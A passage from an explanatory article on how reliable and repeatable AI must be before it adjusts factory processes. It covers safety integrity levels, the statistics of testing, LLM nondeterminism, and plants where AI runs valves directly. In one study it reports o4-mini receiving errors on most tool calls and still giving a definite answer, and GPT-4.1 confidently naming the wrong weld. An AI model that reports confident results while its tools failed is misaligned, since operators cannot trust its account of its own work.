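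The AI would also need to identify the cause of the defect. A camera can show that a seal is weak but not why, and each possible cause needs a different correction. Detectors can learn from thousands of photographs of good seals, but records of operators' adjustments may omit the reasons for them, as they did at the tyre factory. GFT's system currently traces a defect to its likely origin and alerts the team responsible, leaving the correction to people.

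## How reliable and repeatable a factory decision has to be

An AI that corrects a process needs a better track record than one that only flags bad pouches. How much better depends on how often it decides, what a mistake costs and whether anyone would catch it. Reliability is how often a system does its job correctly under stated conditions, and repeatability is how closely its outputs agree when given the same input again. A plant owner can quantify both and work out how much testing is needed to support the figures.

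### How small error rates add up

Suppose an AI chooses the jaw temperature once a minute and gets it right 99.9% of the time. A day has 1,440 minutes, so the AI would make about 1.4 mistakes a day. If the mistakes were independent, about 62% of eight-hour shifts would have none.

The damage depends on how long each mistake lasts. The line makes about 21 pouches a minute. If the next decision corrects the temperature, a day's mistakes spoil about 30 pouches. If each wrong temperature lasts half an hour, they spoil about 900, or 3% of the day's output. Noticing mistakes within a minute would save as many pouches as making the AI 30 times more accurate.

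Errors also build up within a single job. If a job has *n* steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability *r*, then

chance that the whole job succeeds = *r*ⁿ

An AI agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will get twenty steps in a row right only about 82% of the time. Investigating a weak seal could easily take twenty steps, such as finding the right machine, picking the right sensor and fetching the right hours of data. To finish 99% of such jobs correctly, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.95% of the time.

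The formula assumes that nothing repairs a failed step. If the agent noticed half of its failed steps and redid them correctly, each step would in effect succeed 99.5% of the time and the whole job about 90% of the time. An error message from a tool helps only if the agent responds to it, and some agents do not.

### Failure rates for safety functions

The best-known numerical targets for industrial equipment come from IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems. It has four safety integrity levels, or SILs. The targets limit the chance that a safety function fails when needed if the plant needs it once a year or less, and the number of dangerous failures per hour if it works more often or continuously.

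| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour of operation |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

A SIL applies to a safety function, which is a precisely specified action. IEC (2022), the standard's publisher, gives the example of a valve that must open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* points out that there is no SIL 0, so every safety function has to meet at least SIL 1. HSE's usual planning assumption is that an operator misses one alarm in ten, which would fall just short of SIL 1.

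Most production decisions are not safety functions. The over-temperature cut-out at the sealing station might need a SIL if overheated jaws could start a fire, but the choice between 150 and 156 °C would not. The draft third edition likewise mainly concerns failures that could harm people or the environment, according to the scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, although a company could also use it to protect equipment or products. Voting on the draft closed on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3*, and the new edition would replace the one from 2010.

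An AI that sets the temperature every minute works continuously, so the right-hand column of the table applies. An error rate of one in a thousand is easy to misread as SIL 2, because it matches that level in the middle column. At 60 decisions an hour, that error rate produces 0.06 mistakes an hour. If every mistake were dangerous, that would be 6,000 times the limit for SIL 1, but in practice most wrong temperatures would only ruin pouches.

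Control systems also fail for reasons other than wear and tear. The IEC distinguishes random hardware failures from systematic ones, such as software errors and wrong specifications. It cites an HSE study of 34 incidents involving control systems, in which 44% of the primary causes were faults in the specification. More than 60% of the failures were built into the systems before they entered service. A trained model's mistakes are also mostly systematic, because a gap in the training data affects every similar case.

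### How much testing a claim needs

A system that has never failed in testing may still have a substantial failure rate. If it fails in a fraction *p* of trials, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

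The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. That paper applies the rule to tests for harmful outputs, where a model that gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts could still give one in up to 0.57% of cases.

A plant needs about 3,000 trials without an error to show with 95% confidence that an AI is wrong less than once in a thousand decisions. For 99% confidence it needs about 4,600, according to a table from IEC 61508 that *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* reproduces. Engineers ran 5,000 simulated demands on the computer-based protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station to support a claim of this kind.

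Each failure during testing raises the number of trials needed to show that a system is reliable. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control policies that learned by trial and error, gives the numbers for a less demanding claim, that the failure rate is below 5% with 90% confidence: 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 132 with three. If engineers retrain the model after a failure, it is a different model, so strictly they should restart the count.

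To have a good chance of passing, the AI also has to be much more reliable than the claim requires. An AI with a true failure rate of one in 1,000 decisions has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure, while one with a rate of one in 10,000 has about a 74% chance.

At one decision a minute, the sealing station would reach 3,000 decisions in 50 hours. Many of those decisions would share the same roll of film, operator and weather, so they would not be 3,000 independent trials. A more convincing test would cover many rolls, both film types and a few deliberately faulty sensors, though its result would still apply only to the conditions tested.

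Some reliability claims would take too long to verify by testing. A safety function that works continuously would have to run for about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a dangerous failure to show with 95% confidence that it meets SIL 1. This helps explain why IEC 61508 also has requirements for specification, design, maintenance and the competence of the people involved.

The number of faults in a test matters most when judging a fault detector. *Beyond Industrial AI*, a set of NIST slides by Sharp, describes a model for finding faulty batteries during production. The model caught every faulty battery in testing while flagging up to a fifth of all production, but it did not perform as well on more data. Less than 0.001% of the development data came from faulty batteries. Sharp calculates that picking 20% of the batteries at random would have had more than a one in five chance of including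 all the faulty ones. If a test contains a single faulty battery and the model catches it, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of faulty batteries it misses is 95%, however many good batteries are in the test.

### When a human check pays for itself

A plant can tolerate a less reliable AI if a person checks its decisions, but checking costs time. Let *p* be the AI's error rate, *L* the loss from an error that nobody catches, *d* the chance that the reviewer catches an error, and *c* the cost of one review. Without review, the average loss per decision is *pL*. With review, it is *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*. Review is cheaper when

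*pL* > *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*, which simplifies to *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

A mistake costs little in some decisions, such as releasing one pouch that the detector has passed. About one in 3,900 of these pouches is bad. If a bad pouch costs €5 in refunds and an operator who inspects it catches the defect 90% of the time, inspection saves about a tenth of a cent per pouch. Ten seconds of an operator's time at €30 an hour costs about eight cents, roughly 70 times what the inspection saves.

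A wrong change to the jaw temperature costs more. Suppose 2% of the AI's proposals are wrong, and each wrong one spoils 625 pouches worth 20 cents apiece, a loss of €125. Even if the operator catches only half the bad proposals, review saves €1.25 per proposal on average, which is more than the 50 cents that a minute of the operator's time costs.

On these figures, review would cost more than it saved if the AI's error rate fell below 0.8%. But if weak seals reached the shops and led to a €50,000 recall, review would pay for itself at any error rate above one in 50,000. A plant owner who looks only at the AI's accuracy could therefore easily remove the wrong checks.

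Sharp's advice on where to use autonomy fits this calculation. He defines risk as consequences times probability, and recommends keeping a human in the loop for tasks that are important or have many exceptions. He would fully automate highly repetitive operations and the handling of trivial events, where mistakes have little consequence.

The formula leaves out the operator's own mistakes, which can make checking flagged pouches more expensive than throwing them all away. About 81% of the pouches the detector flags are good. If the operator recognises 90% of those, each check saves about 15 cents' worth of pouches and costs eight cents. But if the operator also clears one in ten of the bad pouches, and each of those costs €5, the mistakes add about ten cents per check, bringing the total cost above the saving.

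The reviewer's catch rate, *d*, is the hardest of the four numbers to know, and a plant should measure it instead of assuming it. A reviewer who approves everything has a *d* of zero, so the review never pays for itself. The formula is meant for mistakes that lose money, not ones that could injure someone.

### Measuring the same thing twice

Factories have long tested whether their measuring instruments are repeatable. In a typical measurement-system study, three operators might each measure ten samples of film three times with the same thickness gauge. The spread when one operator measures the same sample again is the gauge's repeatability. The spread between operators is its reproducibility. If these sources of variation are independent, their variances add up:

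*σ*²(measured) = *σ*²(film) + *σ*²(repeatability) + *σ*²(reproducibility)

Suppose the film's thickness varies with a standard deviation of 4 micrometres, and the gauge's repeatability is 1 micrometre and its reproducibility 0.5. The measurement error then has a standard deviation of about 1.1 micrometres, which is 27% of the standard deviation of all the readings (about 4.2). By a common rule of thumb, below 10% is good and above 30% is unacceptable, so this gauge is usable but not very good.

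For yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a pouch's seal is acceptable, inspectors judge the same pouches several times, in a different order and without knowing their earlier answers. The study counts how often each inspector agrees with their own earlier judgement, with colleagues and with the correct answer.

A plant could test an AI assistant the same way, by asking it about the same weak seal twenty times. It might give the sensor as the cause fourteen times and dirty jaws six times.

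### Why an LLM's answers vary

An LLM writes one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a score *z*, and software converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of token *i* = e^(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

The software then picks a token at random according to these probabilities. *T* is the temperature, and lowering it makes the highest-scoring token more likely. If two operators ask for the most likely cause of a weak seal, and the model gives "sensor" a probability of 60% and "dirt" 40%, they will get different answers 48% of the time.

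The output often still varies at temperature zero, even though the software always picks the highest-scoring token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, reports that a large open model gave 80 different answers when it received the same request, to describe the physicist Richard Feynman, 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

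The cause was other people's requests, which a server processes together in batches whose size depends on how busy it is. Batch size can change the order in which the chips add numbers, and this affects the result because computers round as they add. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines Lab, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Inside an LLM the differences are usually tiny, but they can reverse the ranking of two tokens with nearly equal scores, and the rest of the output may then change.

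Such differences matter most when no token is clearly the most likely. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured them on several kinds of chip and found they were significant for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, but negligible for those near 0 or 1. An assistant's answers will therefore tend to vary most on ambiguous faults, where an operator most needs guidance.

Engineers can fix this by rewriting the calculations so that batch size no longer affects them. When Thinking Machines Lab did so, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls identical output a "tractable engineering problem" and describes an alternative, LLM-42, that slows down only the requests that need identical output. Fixing the seed of the random number generator takes less computing time,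 but *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that this controls only the random choice of tokens and does not solve the batching problem.

A plant that rents a model over the internet has less control. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that providers may replace a model without changing its name or announcing the change. An assistant that passed its tests in March could therefore behave differently in April. A plant that needs repeatable answers could run a fixed version of an open model on its own hardware. Medicine manufacturers may have to do this, since a draft European rule would restrict critical uses to deterministic models.

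### Consistent answers and correct ones

An assistant can still be sensitive to how people phrase a question after the randomness is removed. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested agents based on 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on customer-service and general research tasks. They ran every task five times, using temperature zero where the model allowed it, and also reworded the instructions. Most agents handled simulated tool failures well, but many did worse when the same instruction was reworded.

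The researchers measured how consistently an agent succeeds or fails with

consistency = average of (2*s* − 1)² over all tasks

where *s* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all five attempts scores 1, and one that succeeds in four scores 0.36. Consistency was low across all the models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only slightly. Neither set of tasks came from a factory, and newer models have appeared since, so the trend is more useful to a plant owner than the exact scores.

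Rabanser and colleagues conclude that the more autonomy an AI agent has, the more reliable it should have to be. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

Their formula also gives a score of 1 to an agent that fails all five attempts. The ageing sensor at the sealing station errs just as consistently, so it would score very well in a repeatability study.

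Asking an assistant the same question several times and taking the majority answer helps only with random errors. If an assistant randomly gave the same wrong answer 10% of the time and the right answer otherwise, the majority of three answers would be wrong only 2.8% of the time. If the mistake came from an outdated manual, all three answers would probably repeat it.

Newer models still make repeated mistakes of this kind. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-stage analyses. In one category of task, 11 of 13 agents did not get any task right on all three attempts, and the best agent did so on only 11% of tasks. But in another category, whenever OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a task right once, it got it right on all three attempts.

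### The Michigan and General Motors test

A test by the University of Michigan and General Motors shows how such mistakes arise with factory data. *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents* (Ajenifujah, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied ultrasonic metal welding, which manufacturers use to join parts of lithium-ion batteries. A vibrating tool called a horn rubs two pieces of metal together at about 20,000 cycles a second until they bond. Wear on the horn and dirt on the metal are hard to see during production.

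The researchers already had two trained models that estimate these conditions from sensor signals. One labels the welding tool new, worn or damaged, and the other labels the metal surface clean, polished or contaminated. An LLM agent could call these models through software tools, much as a maintenance assistant would. It had to answer questions about a batch of welds, such as which of eight was made with the most worn tool, or which was the first made with a tool that was no longer new.

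Software graded each answer against a key that it calculated from the same two models, so an agent could lose marks only for how it gathered and combined the models' results, not for errors in the models. In July 2026 the researchers asked each of six LLMs six questions, three times over. They then asked three of the questions in 27 different wordings, again three times each.

| Model | Original questions, correct of 18 | Reworded questions, correct of 81 |
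|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18 | 72 |
| o4-mini | 17 | 69 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12 | 58 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7 | 44 |

Scores on the original questions ranged from 39% to 100%. To find out what went wrong, Ajenifujah and colleagues reran the test with every tool call logged, and replayed the failures on four of the questions. Of 72 attempts, 15 failed, all because of how the agent used its tools. In ten cases it never looked up a weld that determined the answer. In four it had the right value but named the wrong weld, and in one it called a tool incorrectly.

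The most common mistake came from loading several welds before reading any of them. The tools hold only one weld in memory, so an agent has to read each weld's values before loading the next. GPT-4.1 often loaded all eight in a row, which left only the last in memory. It then read that weld's values and named the first weld on the list. On one question it gave the same wrong answer in all three runs, so a repeatability check would not have caught the error. Ajenifujah and colleagues point out that a technician would have no reason to question such an answer.

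In October the researchers turned off the setting that lets GPT-4.1 make several tool calls at once. The model then answered correctly in all 60 attempts, up from 25. The model itself had not changed, so its earlier low score reflected its connection to the tools as much as the model.

OpenAI's o4-mini made a different mistake. It passed invented sensor values to a tool that takes no input, got an error message on seven of eight calls, and gave a definite answer anyway. An operator who saw only the answer would have missed the problem, though it was clear from the log.

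The perfect scores are weaker evidence of reliability than they look. With 18 successes in 18 attempts, the exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/18), or about 15%. A plant could not tell from this result whether the agent would be wrong only rarely or about once in every seven questions.

The three models that had perfect scores differed on the reworded questions. Haiku and Sonnet each failed once in 81 attempts, which lowers the upper bound on their failure rates to about 6%. Opus failed nine times, or 11%, with an upper bound of about 19%. These bounds are probably too low, because the 81 attempts were variations on three questions about the same eight welds.

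All of the Claude models' errors were on the question about the most worn tool, where five of the eight welds were almost exactly tied. The models were told to name the first weld on the list in a tie, but those that failed rejected it over a difference of about three parts in a billion. No maintenance team would care about such a difference, so these errors mostly show that engineers need to specify how close two values must be to count as equal.

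More testing would be affordable. A question cost between 2 and 32 cents, so 3,000 attempts would cost about $960 with Opus and $240 with Haiku. Software can also calculate the correct answers, so experts would not need to grade the attempts. Most of the work would be collecting enough different batches of welds.

An agent can get a perfect score on this test and still be wrong about the welds. The tool-wear model was right 92% of the time on surface conditions it hadn't been trained on, while the surface model was right only 57% of the time on tool conditions it hadn't been trained on. If the wear model's errors were independent, it would get all eight labels in a batch right only about half the time. The plant would have to test the whole chain against physical inspections to find out how often the final answer is right.

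A short conventional program is a simpler option for questions that come up every shift. It can answer all six exactly as the key does, and it will give the same answers every time. The LLM's advantage is that a technician can ask it something nobody has written a program for. A plant could use the program for routine decisions and the agent for unusual questions, with a log of every tool call so that someone can check the agent's answer before acting on it.

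## Plants where AI already controls the process

Most plants still leave corrections to people, but a few let AI make them. At a chemical plant in Japan, an AI has adjusted two valves on a distillation column since 2022 without anyone approving each change. A Japanese refinery and a Saudi gas plant have since let AI run larger units. These plants are the best evidence against a general preference for assistance, because their owners chose not to keep a person in charge of every change when they could have done so.

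### Feedback, prediction and trial and error

The PID rule at the sealing station responds to errors that have already happened. This works well for controlling one temperature, but less well when one valve affects several things. Yokogawa, the Japanese company that supplied the AI for the chemical plant and the gas plant, says PID control cannot handle many outside disturbances, such as changes in weather or raw materials. Operators then have to step in.

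Many process plants therefore add advanced process control (APC). Its best-known form, model predictive control, uses a mathematical model to predict how the process would respond to different changes over, say, the next hour. It chooses the sequence of changes with the best predicted result, makes only the first one, and then measures and predicts again. It usually makes these changes by sending new setpoints to the PID loops. According to Yokogawa, APC cannot adapt to sudden vaporisation, large changes in raw materials or changes to the equipment.

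Reinforcement learning works out in advance how to act, by trial and error. The software tries an action, receives a numerical reward, and gradually comes to favour actions that lead to higher rewards. For a distillation column, engineers might define the reward at each step as

reward = −(level error)² − *λ* × steam used

where the level error is how far the liquid in the column is from its target, and *λ* sets how much steam matters. Suppose one action leaves the level 2 points off target and uses 3 tonnes of steam, while another leaves it 1 point off and uses 5 tonnes. If *λ* is 1, the rewards are −7 and −6, so the second action is better. If *λ* is 2, they are −10 and −11, and the first is better. People therefore still decide how to trade quality against energy, but they do it once, when they write the reward. Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the Nara Institute of Science and Technology,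 which developed the algorithm with Yokogawa, calls the design of the reward the key to reinforcement learning in Yokogawa (2023).

A valve may take several minutes to affect the level, so the software has to consider later rewards too. In a standard method called Q-learning, it keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each trial it updates the estimate:

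*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α*[*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

Here *r* is the reward it has just received, and max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is its estimate for the best action in the next situation. *γ*, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count a little less, and *α* sets how far one trial shifts the estimate. Yokogawa's algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), uses a related but more complex update.

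Early trials in reinforcement learning are often bad, so engineers don't want to run them on a real column. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) explains that chemical plants have strict safety and quality limits and usually cannot supply much experimental data. Engineers can train on a simulated plant instead, but detailed simulations may run too slowly to provide enough trials. An alternative is to train the simulator on data. PTQ's *REFINING INDIA 2025* (2025) shows a version of Yokogawa's process that starts with two years of plant records. A simulator built this way may be unreliable in situations that did not occur in those two years.

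### Two valves at ENEOS Materials

The chemical plant in Yokkaichi makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. It belonged to the chemical company JSR until April 2022, when it became part of ENEOS Materials. A distillation column there separates butadiene from substances that boil at similar temperatures. Waste heat from other processes warms the column, and steam makes up any shortfall.

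Operators used to adjust two waste-heat valves by hand while watching how each change affected the liquid level. Changes in air temperature and raw material composition kept disturbing the process. According to *From Automation to Autonomy*, a presentation by a Yokogawa manager (Chai, 2026), the plant had already tried model predictive control and rule-based automation without success.

Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes how the plant gave AI control of its valves, in a project that began in August 2020. FKDPP first learned on a simulator, which took only 30 to 40 learning cycles, according to Chai. Engineers then checked and refined the model using the plant's data and its staff's knowledge. At this stage the AI still only assisted, proposing valve settings that operators typed into the DCS.

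This step tested the AI better than only recording its proposals would have, because operators carried out the proposals on the real column. Everyone could see the results, and a person could still refuse a bad setting.

For 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, the AI set the valve openings itself instead of giving a PID loop targets to follow. That gave it more direct control than an AI at the sealing station would have if it could only send the PLC a new setpoint.

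The operators were nervous at first, because the AI moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. Several called a member of the production team to ask whether they could stop the AI. He and his colleagues said they were not worried, because the plant had safety instrumentation and they could "simply stop the AI and go back to normal DCS operation".

The calls show that a stop button is not enough if operators are unsure whether they may press it. They also show that the people watching the AI were less confident than those who had introduced it. The team says the operators are now comfortable with the AI, but Yokogawa's account does not include the operators' own words about how they felt.

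After a maintenance shutdown, the AI restarted in April 2022 and ran for almost a year before ENEOS Materials formally adopted it in March 2023. In July 2026, Chai reported three years of full operation. The AI keeps the level within 5% of its target, and the team wants to narrow that to about 2%.

### What the Yokkaichi figures show

ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa report that the AI cut steam use by 40% compared with manual control. According to a footnote in the 2023 announcement, this figure covers only the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. If that were half of the column's steam, total use would fall by 20%. The comparison also depends on how well operators did the job before. One team member said that a person cannot operate both valves at the same time, so manual control may have been easy to improve on.

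The companies did not publish a trial that randomly switched between AI and manual control, so some of the saving could have other causes. But outside temperatures varied by about 40 °C over the year, so a mild winter alone probably cannot explain it. According to Yokogawa (2025), an independent panel of engineers gave FKDPP a 2025 Vaaler Award for innovation, but the award is not an independent measurement of the saving.

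Yokogawa's accounts also disagree about the model. The 2023 announcement says the same model stayed in use after engineers modified the plant during the shutdown. The later customer story says a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after the shutdown. Chai's slides list no model changes or tuning but say the AI "learned new process dynamics" after a modification in its second year. A plant owner would need to know which account is right, because a fixed model that tolerates a modified plant needs less retesting than one that engineers have replaced or that keeps learning. European law is also stricter about safety components that keep learning.

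A team member put the AI's reliability at "100%". If failures occur at a constant rate, the rule of three implies that 35 days without one is enough to conclude with 95% confidence only that they happen less than about once every 12 days. Three years without a failure would lower that limit to about once a year. That rate may be acceptable for a column where operators can take back control, but not for the system that prevents an explosion.

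The case still counts against a general preference for assistance. Staff at Yokkaichi had already tried to automate the valves, and one said that "everyone wanted to automate this" because operators had a heavy workload. When a colleague asked younger employees what else they would like the AI to control, he got more suggestions than he expected. At the detergent factories, an experienced operator objected even to advice about line speed. He regarded setting the speed as a matter of skill, whereas the Yokkaichi team describes adjusting the valves as a chore. That difference may matter more to operators than whether the AI advises or acts.

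### Larger units in Kawasaki and Saudi Arabia

ENEOS Corporation also uses AI to control units at its refinery in Kawasaki, with a system it developed with the Japanese AI company Preferred Networks. The system has run a butadiene extraction unit since January 2023, according to ENEOS (2023). It began to run an atmospheric distillation unit, which separates crude oil into products, in January 2024, according to ENEOS (2024).

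Controlling the second unit is much more complex than controlling two valves. The unit has 930 sensors, and the AI monitors 24 key operating factors and adjusts 13 valves at the same time, according to Indian Chemical News' *Eneos and PFN commences world's first AI-based autonomous operation* (2024). ENEOS reports in *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that both units are now in regular operation and run more economically and efficiently than under manual control. The company gives a shortage of experienced operators as a reason for the project. Where skilled operators are scarce, relying on one to control every change may not be the more cautious option.

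At the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, the oil company Aramco uses several coordinated FKDPP agents to remove acid gases from natural gas. A liquid called an amine absorbs the gases, and steam heats the amine to release them so that the plant can reuse it. Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator, evaluated them, and connected them to the plant's existing control system so that its safety functions still applied. It introduced the agents in three phases, each covering more of the process, until they controlled the core of the unit.

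Yokogawa (2025) reported initial results of 10% to 15% less amine and steam use, about 5% less power use, and significantly fewer manual interventions by operators. The savings are probably connected, since using less amine means less liquid to heat and pump. Yokogawa's chief executive said the results had already exceeded expectations, although the companies had not finished their detailed evaluation. Control Global's *AI algorithm helps optimize AGR, and save amine, steam and power* repeated the figures in April 2026 and described the evaluation as still under way.

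All of these figures come from the companies that built or bought the systems, so they are better evidence that direct control works well enough to keep than of exactly how much it saves. ENEOS Materials has kept using its AI for years, which it probably wouldn't have done if operators regularly had to take over control of the column.

Yokogawa has also used FKDPP as an assistant. At a craft brewery in Kyoto Prefecture, the algorithm produced a temperature schedule for fermenting beer, and the brewmaster reviewed it and set each temperature by hand. Fermentation took 240 hours instead of 336, and the beer met all the brewery's quality criteria, according to Control Global. A person can easily carry out this schedule because it changes slowly over ten days, whereas adjusting two valves continuously, day and night, would be a much worse use of an operator's time.

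Direct control may now spread more easily. In November 2026, Yokogawa began selling a version of its CENTUM control system with built-in AI functions (Yokogawa, 2026, in Japanese). *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (Le Fil IA, 2026), an article written by AI agents, says that the AI runs as a block inside the controller and that operators can watch it on their usual screens, as they would a PID loop. A plant would no longer need a separate project to connect the AI, but would still have to train and test a model for its own process.

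### Giving orders to a machine in plain language

FKDPP learns one task and turns sensor readings into valve movements. An LLM can attempt a task it has never practised, but it has to interpret text and choose which command to send. Karthik Gopalakrishnan, a solutions architect at Yokogawa, told Control Global that generative AI can produce recommendations but is "not yet for closed-loop control".

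*Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (Hofmann, Piechulek et al., 2025) reports a test of whether operators could change machine settings by typing ordinary sentences. Five LLMs were each connected to a Siemens PLC on a test bench with settings for motor speed, temperature and two text fields. The LLM could read a setting, write a new value or adjust the old one by a given amount, and ordinary software did the arithmetic. Each model received 50 commands, such as "Add +10 speed and +5°C", and had to get every setting in a command right.

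GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano each carried out 48 commands correctly, GPT-5 mini carried out 49, and two openly available models carried out 45 each. Nine of the 15 failures were sign errors. For example, GPT-5 increased the speed by 10 when told to reduce it by 10. Other models carried out a command twice or misread "drop" as "set".

GPT-5 mini's only failure was to ask for confirmation, which the researchers counted as an error. On a real machine, asking might have been the best response to an unclear command. But even with no wrong actions in 50 attempts, the true error rate could be as high as about 6% (the 95% upper bound), and these commands concerned only four settings.

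Sign errors are hard for a plant to catch. Suppose the sealing jaws are at 150 °C and the operator asks for them to be 10 degrees cooler, but the LLM tries to make them 10 degrees hotter. The PLC would reject 160 °C because it accepts only 145 to 155 °C. If the operator had asked for them to be three degrees cooler, however, the PLC would accept 153 °C instead of 147 °C. Limits therefore keep mistakes small, but they don't block small changes in the wrong direction. Showing the old and new values and waiting for approval would give the operator a chance to notice the error. Hofmann and colleagues say that developers could add such approvals.

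The researchers then moved the system to a robot cell that sprays a polymer coating onto bundles of wires. A smaller open model responded to spoken commands, mostly in German. It coated a wire, cleaned the nozzle, then coated the wire again at a higher speed and over a longer section. This was only a demonstration, so the accuracy figures from the test bench do not apply to the spraying machine.

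Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026 the AI developer Anthropic opened a preview of a shared standard for connecting AI agents to laboratory and factory equipment. The standard gives an agent information about what a device can measure and adjust, and which safety limits apply. QuEra, which builds quantum computers, used it to let an agent control parts of a laser system. According to Anthropic, the agent developed a controller that returns the laser to its required frequency 99.3% of the time without human help. At that rate, if the laser lost its frequency ten times a day, a person would have to step in about once every two weeks.

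In these trials the LLM often worked more like a control engineer than a controller. In another test with a laser, Anthropic's model Claude made small adjustments, checked the beam through a camera and then wrote a fixed script that could align it with a single command. Engineers can read and test such a script before using it, as they would a PLC program, and the LLM does not have to be fast or repeatable while the machine is running. Having LLMs write scripts seems a more promising way to use them in control than having them choose every setting.

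Physical surprises are harder for LLMs. Researchers at the drug company Genentech had to explain to Claude that foam in protein samples was causing errors it had treated as software bugs. Anthropic says such limits still require expert oversight. In separate tests by Anthropic, LLMs supervised a specialised model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. The combination did worse than the specialised model alone, though the strongest LLMs helped it with tasks it could not do by itself.

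### Factories with the lights off

Distillation columns and gas plants process fluids continuously, but in factories that assemble products, parts can arrive bent, missing or in the wrong place. Tesla ran into this problem while trying to increase production of its Model 3 car. It had tried to automate much more of its factory than its rivals had, partly with a complex network of conveyor belts that it later removed. In April 2018 its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on Twitter that "humans are underrated" and that excessive automation had been a mistake.

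Musk's admission does not show that today's AI would fail at the same tasks. But small failure rates compound along an automated line, as they do over the steps of an AI agent's job. If 50 stations in a row each work 99% of the time and there is no storage between them, the line runs about 61% of the time. Workers help keep it running by straightening a part or moving it past a broken conveyor, often without recording that anything went wrong.

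Some factories run with very few people. *Human-in-the-Loop* (Lantu and Lestari, 2026) reviews research on these "lights-out", or "dark", factories. Fanuc, a Japanese robot maker, has used robots to build robots in the dark since 2001. Siemens's electronics plant in Amberg, Germany, is about 75% automated. Foxconn, which assembles electronics, has replaced 60,000 workers in China with robots but still needs people for complex decisions.

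These factories are evidence that manufacturers will remove people from production, but weaker evidence that they trust learned models. Fanuc's plant opened long before modern machine learning, and a robot can repeat a fixed program for years without it. According to Lantu and Lestari, such factories suit products and conditions that vary little. When a factory makes the same few parts every day, engineers can make most decisions in advance.

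People also do more of the work than the name "lights-out" suggests. In early lights-out factories, the machines typically ran alone for one process or one shift, while people handled setup, maintenance and quality control. Lantu and Lestari expect people in newer factories to supervise, deal with exceptions and improve the process. At the sealing station, a skilled technician might still need to change the film, replace the ageing sensor and decide what to do with a doubtful batch after the plant has run unattended overnight.

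The same review reports that human participation fell from 85% in 2020 to 40% in 2025. Those figures probably don't describe factories in general. The review covers 134 papers, more than half of them from Europe, and researchers tend to write about unusually advanced plants. Deloitte found that companies had scaled only about one in five AI uses across their sites, which suggests much slower change.

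### What made direct control acceptable

No plant tried direct control without safeguards, so there is no way to tell which safeguards mattered most. But the Yokkaichi and Fadhili projects share many features, some of which address the objections to autonomous control.

The first is that the task is limited. The AI at Yokkaichi can move two valves, but it cannot switch to a different product or change its own reward. A limited task can still involve many valves, such as the 13 at Kawasaki, but engineers must be able to list what the AI may change and what result they want. They also need a quick, trustworthy measurement of that result. The column's level sensor shows within minutes whether the AI is working well.

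The projects also kept the means to recover from a bad decision separate from the AI. If the AI moved a valve the wrong way at Yokkaichi, operators could return to normal control, and the safety instrumentation would still work if they reacted too late. But returning to normal control is only easy while operators remember how to run the valves by hand, so after several years of automatic operation, a plant would have to make sure they still practise.

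Training on a simulator let the AI make its worst mistakes where they did no harm, and the gradual handover then checked for anything the simulator might have got wrong. APC went through similar stages over about 30 years, according to *Earning The Right To Close The Loop in Industrial AI*, an itotinsider article sponsored by the software company TwinThread. The table compares the article's history of APC with the handover at Yokkaichi.

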